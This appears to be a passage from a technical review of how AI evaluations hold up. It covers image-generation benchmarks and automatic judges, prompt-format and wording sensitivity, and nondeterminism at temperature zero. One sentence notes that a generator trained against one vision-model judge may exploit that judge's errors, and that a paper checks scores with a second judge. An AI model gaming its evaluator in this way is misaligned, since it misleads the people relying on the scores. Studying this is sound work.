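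The detector agreed with people on 83% of 1,200 images, while two people agreed with each other on 88%. The best generator, IF-XL, got 61% of images right. No model got more than 15% right when the request specified positions, or more than 35% when it specified two objects with different colours. In the two-colour images, models often gave each object the other's colour or applied the colours to the background. Stable Diffusion XL, a popular open model of the time, was typical. *DraCo* lists its scores as 98% for one object, 39% for counts and 15% for positions.

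### A judge that fell behind

GenEval became a standard test, and papers commonly reported gains of two or three points on it. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether GenEval's scores were still valid by collecting over 23,000 human judgements of images from eight generators, six of which appear here.

| Generator | GenEval's own score | Score from people |
| --- | --- | --- |
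| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Flux.1-dev (2024) | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel (2025) | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The automatic judge scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 17.7 points too low and ranked it below Bagel, which people found clearly worse. The detector was trained on a fixed collection of photographs, and newer generators make pictures unlike them. In one case, it misidentified a correctly drawn toothbrush in the sky as a bird. Comparing boxes also fails for "a suitcase under a table", because the two boxes largely overlap in a correct picture.

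*EPIC* (2026) found the same pattern in images from its own generation method. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had marked as failures and accepted 190 of them. This check uses one model to judge another, and it covers only the failures, so it doesn't show how many bad images GenEval accepts.

Many systems now have a language model expand the prompt into a detailed description before generating the image. With expanded prompts, the four newest generators in the study scored between 94.8% and 96.7% when judged by people, which leaves the test little room to measure further improvement.

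Replacing the detector with a model that answers questions about images doesn't fully solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues tried three such judges, released between August 2024 and September 2025. When they asked one question about the whole prompt, each judge agreed less with people about images from generators newer than the judge. Asking about each part of the prompt separately reduced this decline. *DynEval* (2026) also reports failures in several older judges, including one that has trouble with negation and counting.

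### Which errors have gone

Kamath and colleagues also wrote a harder test. Each of its 800 prompts combines three to ten parts, where a part is an object, attribute, count or relation. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five parts. For half of the prompts, people marked whether each part was right or wrong in the generated images.

| Share of parts that people marked right | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
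| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 55% | 74% | 99% | 99% |
| Attributes | 30% | 42% | 86% | 91% |
| Verbs, such as "chasing" | 18% | 29% | 71% | 87% |
| Positions | 12% | 16% | 60% | 70% |
| Counts, two to seven | 22% | 29% | 70% | 70% |

Image generators now rarely leave out requested objects, and they usually give colours and materials to the right object. The best models of 2025 still got counts and positions wrong nearly a third of the time or more.

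Even a modest error rate per part makes a model fail most long prompts. Gemini got 84.4% of all parts right. If its errors were independent, it would get every part right in $0.844^3 = 60\%$ of three-part prompts and $0.844^{10} = 18\%$ of ten-part prompts. The actual figures were 58% and 4%. The results stay close to this calculation up to six parts, then fall below it. Long prompts may contain more of the difficult parts, or the parts may interfere with each other. Chance also accounts for some of the difference, because there were only 50 images at each length. Across all lengths, the best result was 35.8%, from Qwen-Image with expanded prompts.

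The automatic score for this test asks a vision model about each part and records the probability $p_i$ that it gives to the right answer. The score for an image with $N$ parts is the geometric mean:

$$\left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N\right)^{1/N}$$

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43, so one bad part lowers the geometric mean more. When a correct and an incorrect image are picked at random, the correct one scores higher 94.5% of the time. But the score is not a success rate. Gemini scored 44.6, although people found only 31.0% of its images fully correct. The vision model's scores for verbs were also far too low, averaging 31 for the four newest generators, compared with 65 from people.

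An image generator trained to score well with one vision model may exploit that model's mistakes. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) therefore reports scores from a second, unrelated vision model that answers the same questions.

### The hardest prompts of 2026

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 prompts that are especially difficult for current models. One is for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. Grading starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice, and the picture scores zero if any answer is no. For most of the hard questions, a vision model draws boxes or lines on the picture until it judges them accurate, and an ordinary program then counts the boxes or checks whether the line from the needle meets the sun.

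This works much better than asking the vision model directly. On 117 hard questions that need such marks, agreement with people rose from 68.4% to 91.5%. Over all 365 questions in the human study, agreement was 95.3%.

The table gives the percentage of prompts for which everything in the image was right, for five of the nine areas and for the whole test. Nano Banana is another name for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

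| System | Written text | Quantity | Space and 3D | Physics | Hidden calculation | All areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nano Banana | 7.8 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 41.5 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 55.8 | 33.0 |
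| GPT-6 Astra, writing code that draws the image | 65.4 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 25.6 | 58.4 | 40.5 |

A model that people scored at 96.7% on the old test gets 5.5% on Hu and colleagues' test. Neither score reflects everyday use, because the old prompts are very easy and Hu and colleagues chose theirs to be difficult.

The fourth row is the most informative because it shows that rewriting the prompt more than doubles the score without changing the image model. In the dice example, a language model can work out which numbers add up to 131 and list them, so the image model only has to draw them. Many of the failures are therefore in planning. Spatial prompts did not improve, perhaps because a description in words can't ensure that the image model draws perspective correctly.

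GPT-6 Astra scored highest by writing a program that places each object exactly. Its pictures got a lower automatic rating for beauty, 4.61 out of 10 compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

The test leaves out any image in which the vision model can't mark the relevant objects, which happened more often with weaker generators. If such images are usually bad, the weaker generators' scores are too high and the true gaps between generators are larger.

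The physics prompts test still images, for example on whether jets of water from different heights land in different places. Videos must also show motion correctly. In 2024, Hritik Bansal and colleagues introduced VideoPhy, a test in which people judged generated videos. About 40% of the videos from the best model, CogVideoX-5B, both matched the caption and obeyed everyday physics. Video generators have changed a lot since then, so this is a historical figure.

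### Extra fingers and other mixtures

Some false details are unrelated to the prompt. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model without prompts on small black-and-white pictures. Each picture had three columns. The first contained a triangle with probability one half, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with the same probability. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but a small fraction of the generated ones did.

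To find out why, the researchers trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers instead of pictures. The numbers formed three narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a value such as 1.5 essentially never occurred. When the researchers drew 100 million samples from the model, some lay in the gaps between the clusters. They call this mode interpolation. It differs from mode collapse, in which a model fails to generate some kinds of data that exist.

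The cause lies in the score function, which tells the model which way to push a sample and how hard:

$$s(x) = \frac{d}{dx} \log p(x)$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the data. Just left of the midpoint between the first two clusters, at 1.49, the correct push is about −189, towards 1. Just right of it, at 1.51, the push is about +189, towards 2. A neural network tends to learn a smoother curve that passes through zero gradually. Samples near the middle then get only a weak push in either direction, and some of them are still in the gap when the process ends.

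The model produced fewer such samples when it had more training data or took more denoising steps. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 widened the gap beside it and made these samples much rarer there. On a grid of 25 clusters in a plane, they appeared only between nearest neighbouring clusters.

Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and it produced hands with extra or missing fingers. Mode interpolation is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker here than for the clusters. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel would produce a faint double exposure, not a solid sixth finger, so the mixing can't simply work that way.

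These samples can also be detected while the model is generating them. In the last few denoising steps, an ordinary sample changes little, while a sample stuck between clusters keeps changing. By discarding samples that varied too much, the researchers removed over 95% of the hallucinations in their artificial datasets and kept 96% of the valid samples. If 100 of 10,000 samples were hallucinations, this filter would remove about 95 of them, along with about 400 valid samples. That loss is acceptable when new samples are easy to generate.

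### The worst likely image

An average score can hide occasional bad failures. Suppose one generator's images score 0.9 four times out of five and 0.1 otherwise, while another's always score 0.7. The first has the higher average, 0.74, but many users would prefer the second.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reliability*, propose reporting the worst score within a set of likely outputs:

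$$\min_{\hat{y} \in C(x)} \rho(\hat{y}, y) \quad \text{where} \quad P\left(\hat{Y} \in C(X)\right) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of likely images for the prompt $x$, and $\rho$ measures how similar an image is to a reference $y$, which can be a real photograph or the prompt itself. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the set must contain at least 90% of outputs. In the example, only 80% of the first generator's images are good, so its set has to include some bad ones. Its reliability score is 0.1, and the second generator's is 0.7.

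Real images have too many pixels for a direct search, so the method compresses each one into a short code. It fits a region around the typical codes for a prompt, then measures how far the code of each image set aside for calibration lies outside that region. With 99 calibration images, it widens the region by the 90th smallest distance. It then searches the widened region for the code whose decoded image scores worst.

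Gao and colleagues applied this to four generators, using captions and photographs from a standard collection. In the table, $\rho$ compares the DINOv2 features of the generated image with those of the real photograph. The averages were calculated from the published scores and differences.

| Generator | Average similarity | Reliability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.462 | −0.148 |
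| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.453 | −0.137 |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | 0.441 | −0.140 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.440 | −0.141 |

The generator with the best average score has the worst reliability score. But when $\rho$ is CLIP's similarity between image and caption, the same generator ranks third on average and first on reliability. The ranking depends on the measure as well as on whether average or worst cases are compared. The reliability scores in the table differ by at most 0.012.

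Scores below zero mean that the worst image has essentially nothing in common with the photograph. Either all four generators fail completely on some likely outputs, or the search finds images that the generators would hardly ever make. The second is possible because the decoder, not the generator, draws the images in the set. The 90% guarantee requires the decoder to reproduce the generator's outputs faithfully, and Gao and colleagues found that the guarantee fails when the decoder is poor. The 90% is also an average over prompts, so for an unusual prompt the set may contain much less than 90% of the outputs.

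A worst-case score also can't detect errors that its similarity measure misses. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, CLIP's similarity agreed with people about counts 22 points less often than the object detector did. A generator that always drew four chairs when asked for three could therefore appear reliable.

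## From 2023: answers that change with the wording of the question

A multiple-choice question has the same right answer however the user writes it, so a language model is unstable if it answers correctly after "Answer:" but incorrectly after "ANSWER". A different output isn't always a sign of instability, since two wordings of a request for a picture can lead to different pictures that are both right. Researchers had to search for the tiny changes that mislead image classifiers, but people change the wording and layout of their prompts all the time without thinking about it.

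### Colons, capitals and line breaks

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts. They treated a prompt as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. They used a small grammar to vary the separators, the spacing, the capitalization of the labels and the numbering of lists. The words stayed the same, so the meaning did not change.

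The researchers used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, put one or five worked examples in each prompt, and drew ten random formats per task. They defined the spread as the gap between the best and the worst format:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{acc}(p_i) - \min_i \text{acc}(p_i)$$

where $\text{acc}(p_i)$ is the model's accuracy with format $p_i$. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. In one task, which sorts passages by type of stereotype, replacing two colons with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

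Testing more formats can only widen the spread. Going from 10 to 20 formats would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more worked examples and extra training in following instructions did not remove the sensitivity to format.

A user also can't expect to improve a format by making small changes and keeping each one that helps. When the researchers made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, the same share as if the three accuracies had been in random order.

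### When the format decides the ranking

Suppose a researcher compares two models and tries three formats. These figures are invented:

| | "Question: … Answer: …" | "QUESTION … ANSWER …" | "question – … answer – …" | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 74% | 65% | 72% | 9 points |
| Model B | 70% | 71% | 68% | 3 points |

Testing only the first format would put Model A 4 points ahead, and testing only the second would put Model B 6 points ahead. Averaged over the three formats, the two models' scores differ by less than a point.

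Sclar and colleagues found that changing the prompt format can reverse which of two models scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other model led by at least 2 points with another format about 14% of the time. Both results were statistically significant in 76% of those reversals, so chance in the choice of test questions explains few of them. The researchers recommend reporting the range of scores over several formats.

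Rewording has similar effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study of 20 models and 39 tasks by Mizrahi and colleagues, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking. In another 2024 study, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best.

### Faults in the marking

Some of this spread comes from how researchers mark the answers. One common method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, such as "A" and "B", and takes the highest as its choice, so the model doesn't write an answer. If the format makes the model likely to begin with "The answer is", the probabilities of the single letters may reveal little about what it would have written. Another method looks for an exact string, and can mark a right answer wrong because it contains extra words.

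Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They compared fixed marking rules with a second language model that judged whether each answer had the right meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the fixed rules gave Gemma-2-9B an accuracy between 25% and 90%, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.)

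Rankings became steadier too. Hua and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if all templates rank the models in the same order. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, it rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. For mathematics problems, where the fixed rules already recognised equivalent expressions, both methods gave a correlation of about 0.96 across all seven models.

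This is strong evidence that poor marking can create apparent instability, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier spread was real. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared option probabilities, one of the methods Hua and colleagues criticise. In Sclar and colleagues' data, one small formatting change moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases with exact matching and in 11% with option probabilities, so the marking method mattered. But Sclar and colleagues tested older models and made typographical changes, while Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the templates. Separating the effect of marking from real instability would require marking the older models' written answers by meaning.

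Hua and colleagues also had people mark all 12 answers to each of 50 questions per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were all right or all wrong, which the researchers take as a sign that templates hardly matter. Yet for the other 27%, and for 48% on GPQA, whether the answer was right depended on the template. The average stays steady because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong, which can also happen in the ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents. A steady average is enough for comparing models, but someone who asks a question once can still get a wrong answer because of its wording.

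Rigid marking also resembles some real uses. If a program expects a single letter and the model writes a sentence, the program may fail even if the sentence gives the right answer.

### Errors that people can't predict

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues asked in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024) whether sensitivity to wording and two other faults were declining as models developed. They compared 32 models from three families: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. Some were raw models, trained only to predict text. The others had been trained further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

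The models worked on five kinds of task. The last column gives each example's difficulty as the percentage of people expected to fail it.

| Task | Example | What makes it harder | Expected failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | Add 24,427 and 7,120 | More carrying | 35% |
| Anagrams | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | More letters | 50% |
| Geography | Name the largest city within 27 km of Toronto | Less well-known cities | 92% |
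| Science | Choose what happens when light shines through a diamond | Human estimates of difficulty | 37% |
| Transforming text | Extract the domain from an email address | Longer texts and more changes | 39% |

The researchers asked every model each question in 15 natural phrasings, at a temperature of zero. They sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers include refusals, evasions and text that doesn't answer the question.

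Their first measure, difficulty concordance, is highest when a model solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. Suppose one model solves every question in the easier half of a test and none in the harder half, while another solves 70% of the easier half and 60% of the harder half. The second has a higher average score, 65% against 50%, but only the first has a range of difficulty in which users can rely on every answer.

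The second measure is prudence. The researchers call an answer prudent if it is correct or avoidant, so only wrong answers lower a model's prudence.

The third, prompting stability, is the chance that a verdict stays the same under another phrasing. For correctness, it is

$$s_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{right under } p' \mid \text{right under } p) + P(\text{not right under } p' \mid \text{not right under } p)\right]$$

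where $p$ and $p'$ are random phrasings of the same question. The researchers rescale the result, which lies between 0.5 and 1, to run from 0 to 100. Suppose a model gets one question right in all 15 phrasings and another in only 5. The first probability is then 0.83 and the second is 0.67. Their average is 0.75, which becomes a stability of 50.

### The title and the data

Instruction-trained models gave more correct answers than raw models and were more stable when questions were reworded. In each family, the most powerful instruction-trained models did best on both measures. "Less reliable" in the paper's title therefore does not mean more sensitive to wording, although some instability remained at every level of difficulty.

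The claim in the title is based on the other two measures. The instruction-trained models avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers, and their errors matched human ideas of difficulty less well. The models still made more errors on harder questions, but they made some at every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest ones. In a separate study, people checking the models' answers often overlooked mistakes on difficult questions.

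Zhou and colleagues use "reliability" to mean that errors follow a pattern people can understand and plan around. The headline of the Universitat Politècnica de València's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, omits this qualification, though co-author Wout Schellaert adds "from a human point of view" in AlphaGalileo's version under the same headline.

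The researchers counted a raw model as avoidant, and therefore prudent, when it rambled instead of answering a question. Users can easily spot rambling, which supports the researchers' concern about convincing errors, but rambling isn't caution. The decline in avoidance isn't permanent either. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often than the older o4-mini.

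The newest models in the *Nature* study are from 2023. In a later document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same three faults in newer models, including the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. They describe the examples as anecdotal. Because the examples were selected, they can show that the faults still exist but not whether they have become rarer.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

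People often leave out details at first and add them later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one original problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The question is how long he will need. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers in later messages.

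GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a right answer or the pieces ran out, so the model could have several attempts. The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six kinds of task, with ten runs in each setting, for a total of over 200,000 conversations. Each run got a score $S_i$ from 0 to 100, and they calculated three figures for each instruction:

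$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

$\bar{P}$ is the average over the $N$ runs. Aptitude $A$ estimates what the model can do in a good run, and unreliability $U$ is the gap between a good run and a bad one. A model that always solves the same six of ten instructions and never the other four has an average and an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. A model that solves all ten instructions in six runs out of ten also averages 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

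To check whether the rephrasing itself caused errors, the researchers also gave each model all the pieces in one message. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
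| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, putting the pieces of the instruction in one message preserved 95% of the original score, but revealing them gradually reduced it by 39%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were affected even when the instruction came in just two parts. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others.

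Average aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models mostly lose consistency, not ability. However, the measures are biased towards this conclusion because four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong. If a model's success rate on an instruction from one of these tasks falls from ten runs in ten to three in ten, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The figures show that the models could still succeed sometimes, but the rise in unreliability could include a good deal of lost ability.

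The main problem seems to be that the models answer too soon. They guessed at missing details, offered a full solution and then relied on it even when new information contradicted it. Reasoning models wrote replies that were about a third longer, which left more room for such guesses. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not have this problem when translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time, because later sentences rarely required changes to the earlier translation.

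Lowering the temperature helped much less than it did with single messages. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 with the original instructions but about 30 in the split conversations, even when the simulated user was also set to zero. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Repeating all earlier pieces of the instructions in every message raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it scored with complete instructions. Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask for a summary of everything they have said so far and paste it into a new conversation.

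Real users may do better or worse than the simulated one. They can notice and correct a wrong assumption, but they can also forget a requirement or change their minds, whereas every simulated conversation could supply all the necessary information. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so its numbers are only a baseline for later models.

### Typos and paraphrases in 2026

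More recent tests suggest that rewording now has only a small effect on the average scores of some leading models, while typos still lower them by several points. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests in four ways. They introduced typos and misplaced spaces, padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, added text such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in points, from the original questions to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over the six tests.

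| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding is the most similar of the four to the formatting changes of 2023. The two commercial models are far steadier than Llama 3.1 8B on padding, but their advantage is much smaller on typos. The damaged questions were still answerable, since 99.8% of a checked sample kept all the crucial information.

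The paraphrase column may make the models look better than they are. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have tidied up the questions, making them easier than the varied wordings people would use. GPT-5 may do better than its figures suggest, because it ran with minimal reasoning. The researchers ran each variant only once, so some of the differences might have occurred even with identical wording. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may be less sensitive to wording.

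Romanou and colleagues also calculate brittleness, the share of the variation in correctness that comes from different wordings of the same question, as opposed to some questions being harder than others. If $q$ is the share of wordings under which a model gets a question right, and $\mu$ is the average of $q$ over all questions, then for one model and one test

$$\text{brittleness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

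In the earlier example of two questions, one right in all 15 phrasings and one right in 5, the brittleness is 50%. Simple algebra shows that brittleness and the correctness stability used by Zhou and colleagues always add up to 100%, so the two studies measure the same property.

Brittleness reached about 50% for some models. Because it is a share of the variation in a model's results, and a very accurate model has little variation, this is less serious than it sounds. If a model with 50% brittleness is right 90% of the time, two random wordings of a question lead to different verdicts in 9% of cases. If it is right 60% of the time, with the same brittleness, they do so in 24% of cases. A model can therefore become more dependable for its users while its brittleness stays the same.

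Rankings are still fragile, as a single kind of change altered the order of the models in 63% of cases. When several models have similar scores, a small drop can make two of them swap places, so that figure doesn't mean that the best and worst models often trade positions.

Reasoning before answering does not reliably make models less sensitive to wording. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 arithmetic problems from 42% to 90%, but typos then reduced it to 70%. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (2026) tested models that score a recorded attempt at a task against a written instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores less sensitive to paraphrases of the instruction but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's more sensitive. Larger models within a family also tended to be more sensitive, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues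 found for question answering. This may be because a score on a scale can shift slightly with each wording, whereas a sum has only one right answer.

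## From 2023: identical questions that get different answers

In tests from 2023 onwards, language models often produced different text from identical prompts, even with the temperature set to zero. Many users think this setting prevents such variation. It removes the deliberate randomness, so a network with fixed weights should turn the same prompt into the same text every time.

### Temperature zero put to the test

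For *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent GPT-3.5 each of 829 programming problems five times and ran the resulting programs on the same tests. For some problems, no test produced the same output from all five programs. The table shows how common such problems were in three standard collections.

| Collection | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
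| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeContests | 75.8% | 43.6% |
| APPS | 51.0% | 27.4% |
| HumanEval | 47.6% | 18.3% |

The researchers also asked for five programs within a single request. On CodeContests at temperature zero, these gave the same output on practically every test, while programs from five separate requests all agreed on only 37% of tests. So the cause was probably something that changed between requests. There was no agreed explanation at the time, but Ouyang and colleagues list rounding, unreliable processors and a network design that sends different tokens through different parts of the model as possible causes.

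Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature set to zero and a fixed seed. They counted how often all ten responses were identical, and how often all ten gave the same answer even if the wording differed. These are some of the results when the prompt included a few worked examples.

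| Model and task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten | Right at least once | Right all ten times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, following directions | 46% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o, European history | 9% | 81% | 89% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50% | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5, college mathematics | 76% | 89% | 39% | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 0% | 7% | 75% | 3% |

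GPT-4o got 44 of the 100 mathematics questions right every time and another 44 right only sometimes. Total scores varied less, but on some tasks the best and worst runs were up to 15 points apart. Atil and colleagues extracted the answers with hand-written rules, so marking errors may explain some of the differences.

Longer outputs were less stable, as one would expect if each token has a small chance of differing between runs. If that chance were one in a thousand, two runs would produce the same 100-token text about 90% of the time, but the same 1,000-token text only about 37% of the time. Agents write many texts in a row, so their runs have even more chances to diverge.

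Two further results were clues to the cause. Llama-3-8B gave identical outputs when the researchers ran it on their own processors without the usual speed optimizations. Their fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 was more stable than the public one, and they suspected this was because no other customers were using it.

### Rounding and the order of addition

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gave the explanation that later systems have built on. The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. A computer that kept three significant digits could store 1230 and 23.4 exactly, but it would have to round their sum, 1253.4, to 1250.

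The order of addition therefore matters. If the computer adds 4 to 1230, it gets 1234 and rounds it back to 1230, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If it adds the two 4s first, they are large enough to count:

$$(1230 + 4) + 4 \to 1230, \qquad 1230 + (4 + 4) \to 1240$$

Real computers usually keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero. Language models often use a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two to three decimal digits, although chips generally use more digits while adding.

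Rounding barely affected the scores of image generators retrained with the same seed. Those scores average over tens of thousands of pictures, whereas a single different token can change the rest of a generated text.

### Why the order changes

Most language models run on GPUs, chips with many cores working at the same time. In some GPU programs, each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, and the cores finish in an unpredictable order. This is the usual explanation for why identical questions get different answers, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that the calculations a language model performs to generate text normally don't work this way. When the company repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

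The number of requests that the server handles together does change. Processing one request at a time would waste most of a GPU's capacity, so the server combines requests from different users into a batch. A large batch has enough sums for every core to compute whole ones, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each sum between several cores and combines their partial results. In the three-digit example, a single core that adds 1230, 4 and 4 in that order gets 1230. If a second core adds the two 4s separately, the total is 1240.

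The server would produce identical results if it received identical batches again. But users can't see or control how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. No text passes from one user's request to another's. Chips other than GPUs would have the same problem, because batching causes it.

The remedy is to make the calculation batch-invariant, which means adding up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. The hardest part is attention, the step in which the network combines information from all the earlier tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, an ordinary program might split this sum into four pieces of 250, but use a different number of pieces when the server is busier. The batch-invariant version fixes the piece size at 256 tokens, so it always splits this text into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

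Fixed sizes also deal with a second source of variation. A server may process a long prompt in several parts, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. Either can change how the program groups the numbers, even when no one else is using the server.

### From a rounding error to a different text

At temperature zero, most rounding errors have no visible effect, because the most probable token is usually well ahead. But they can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the two leading tokens have scores of 15.02 and 15.01. If a different order of addition lowers the first score by 0.02, the program picks the second token instead. The rest of the answer can then differ too, even without another near tie.

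Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, in a sentence about where Feynman was born, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must have come from later splits within the larger group.

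Queens is part of New York City, so both continuations are true. The test counted texts as different whether or not their facts differed, so many of the 80 may have been equally accurate.

With batch-invariant code, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the code changed only how the computer did the arithmetic. In a separate speed test, a smaller model on one GPU took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the normal code, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention step.

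### The cost of repeatable answers

Other developers soon found faster ways to make outputs repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In one test that randomly batched prompts of different lengths together, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt over 50 trials, while the deterministic mode produced the same output every time.

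This mode can also repeat an answer at temperatures above zero. The program uses the seed to generate a random number for each candidate token, adds it to the token's score and takes the highest total. A different seed can still change the answer. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results, because it was significantly slower.

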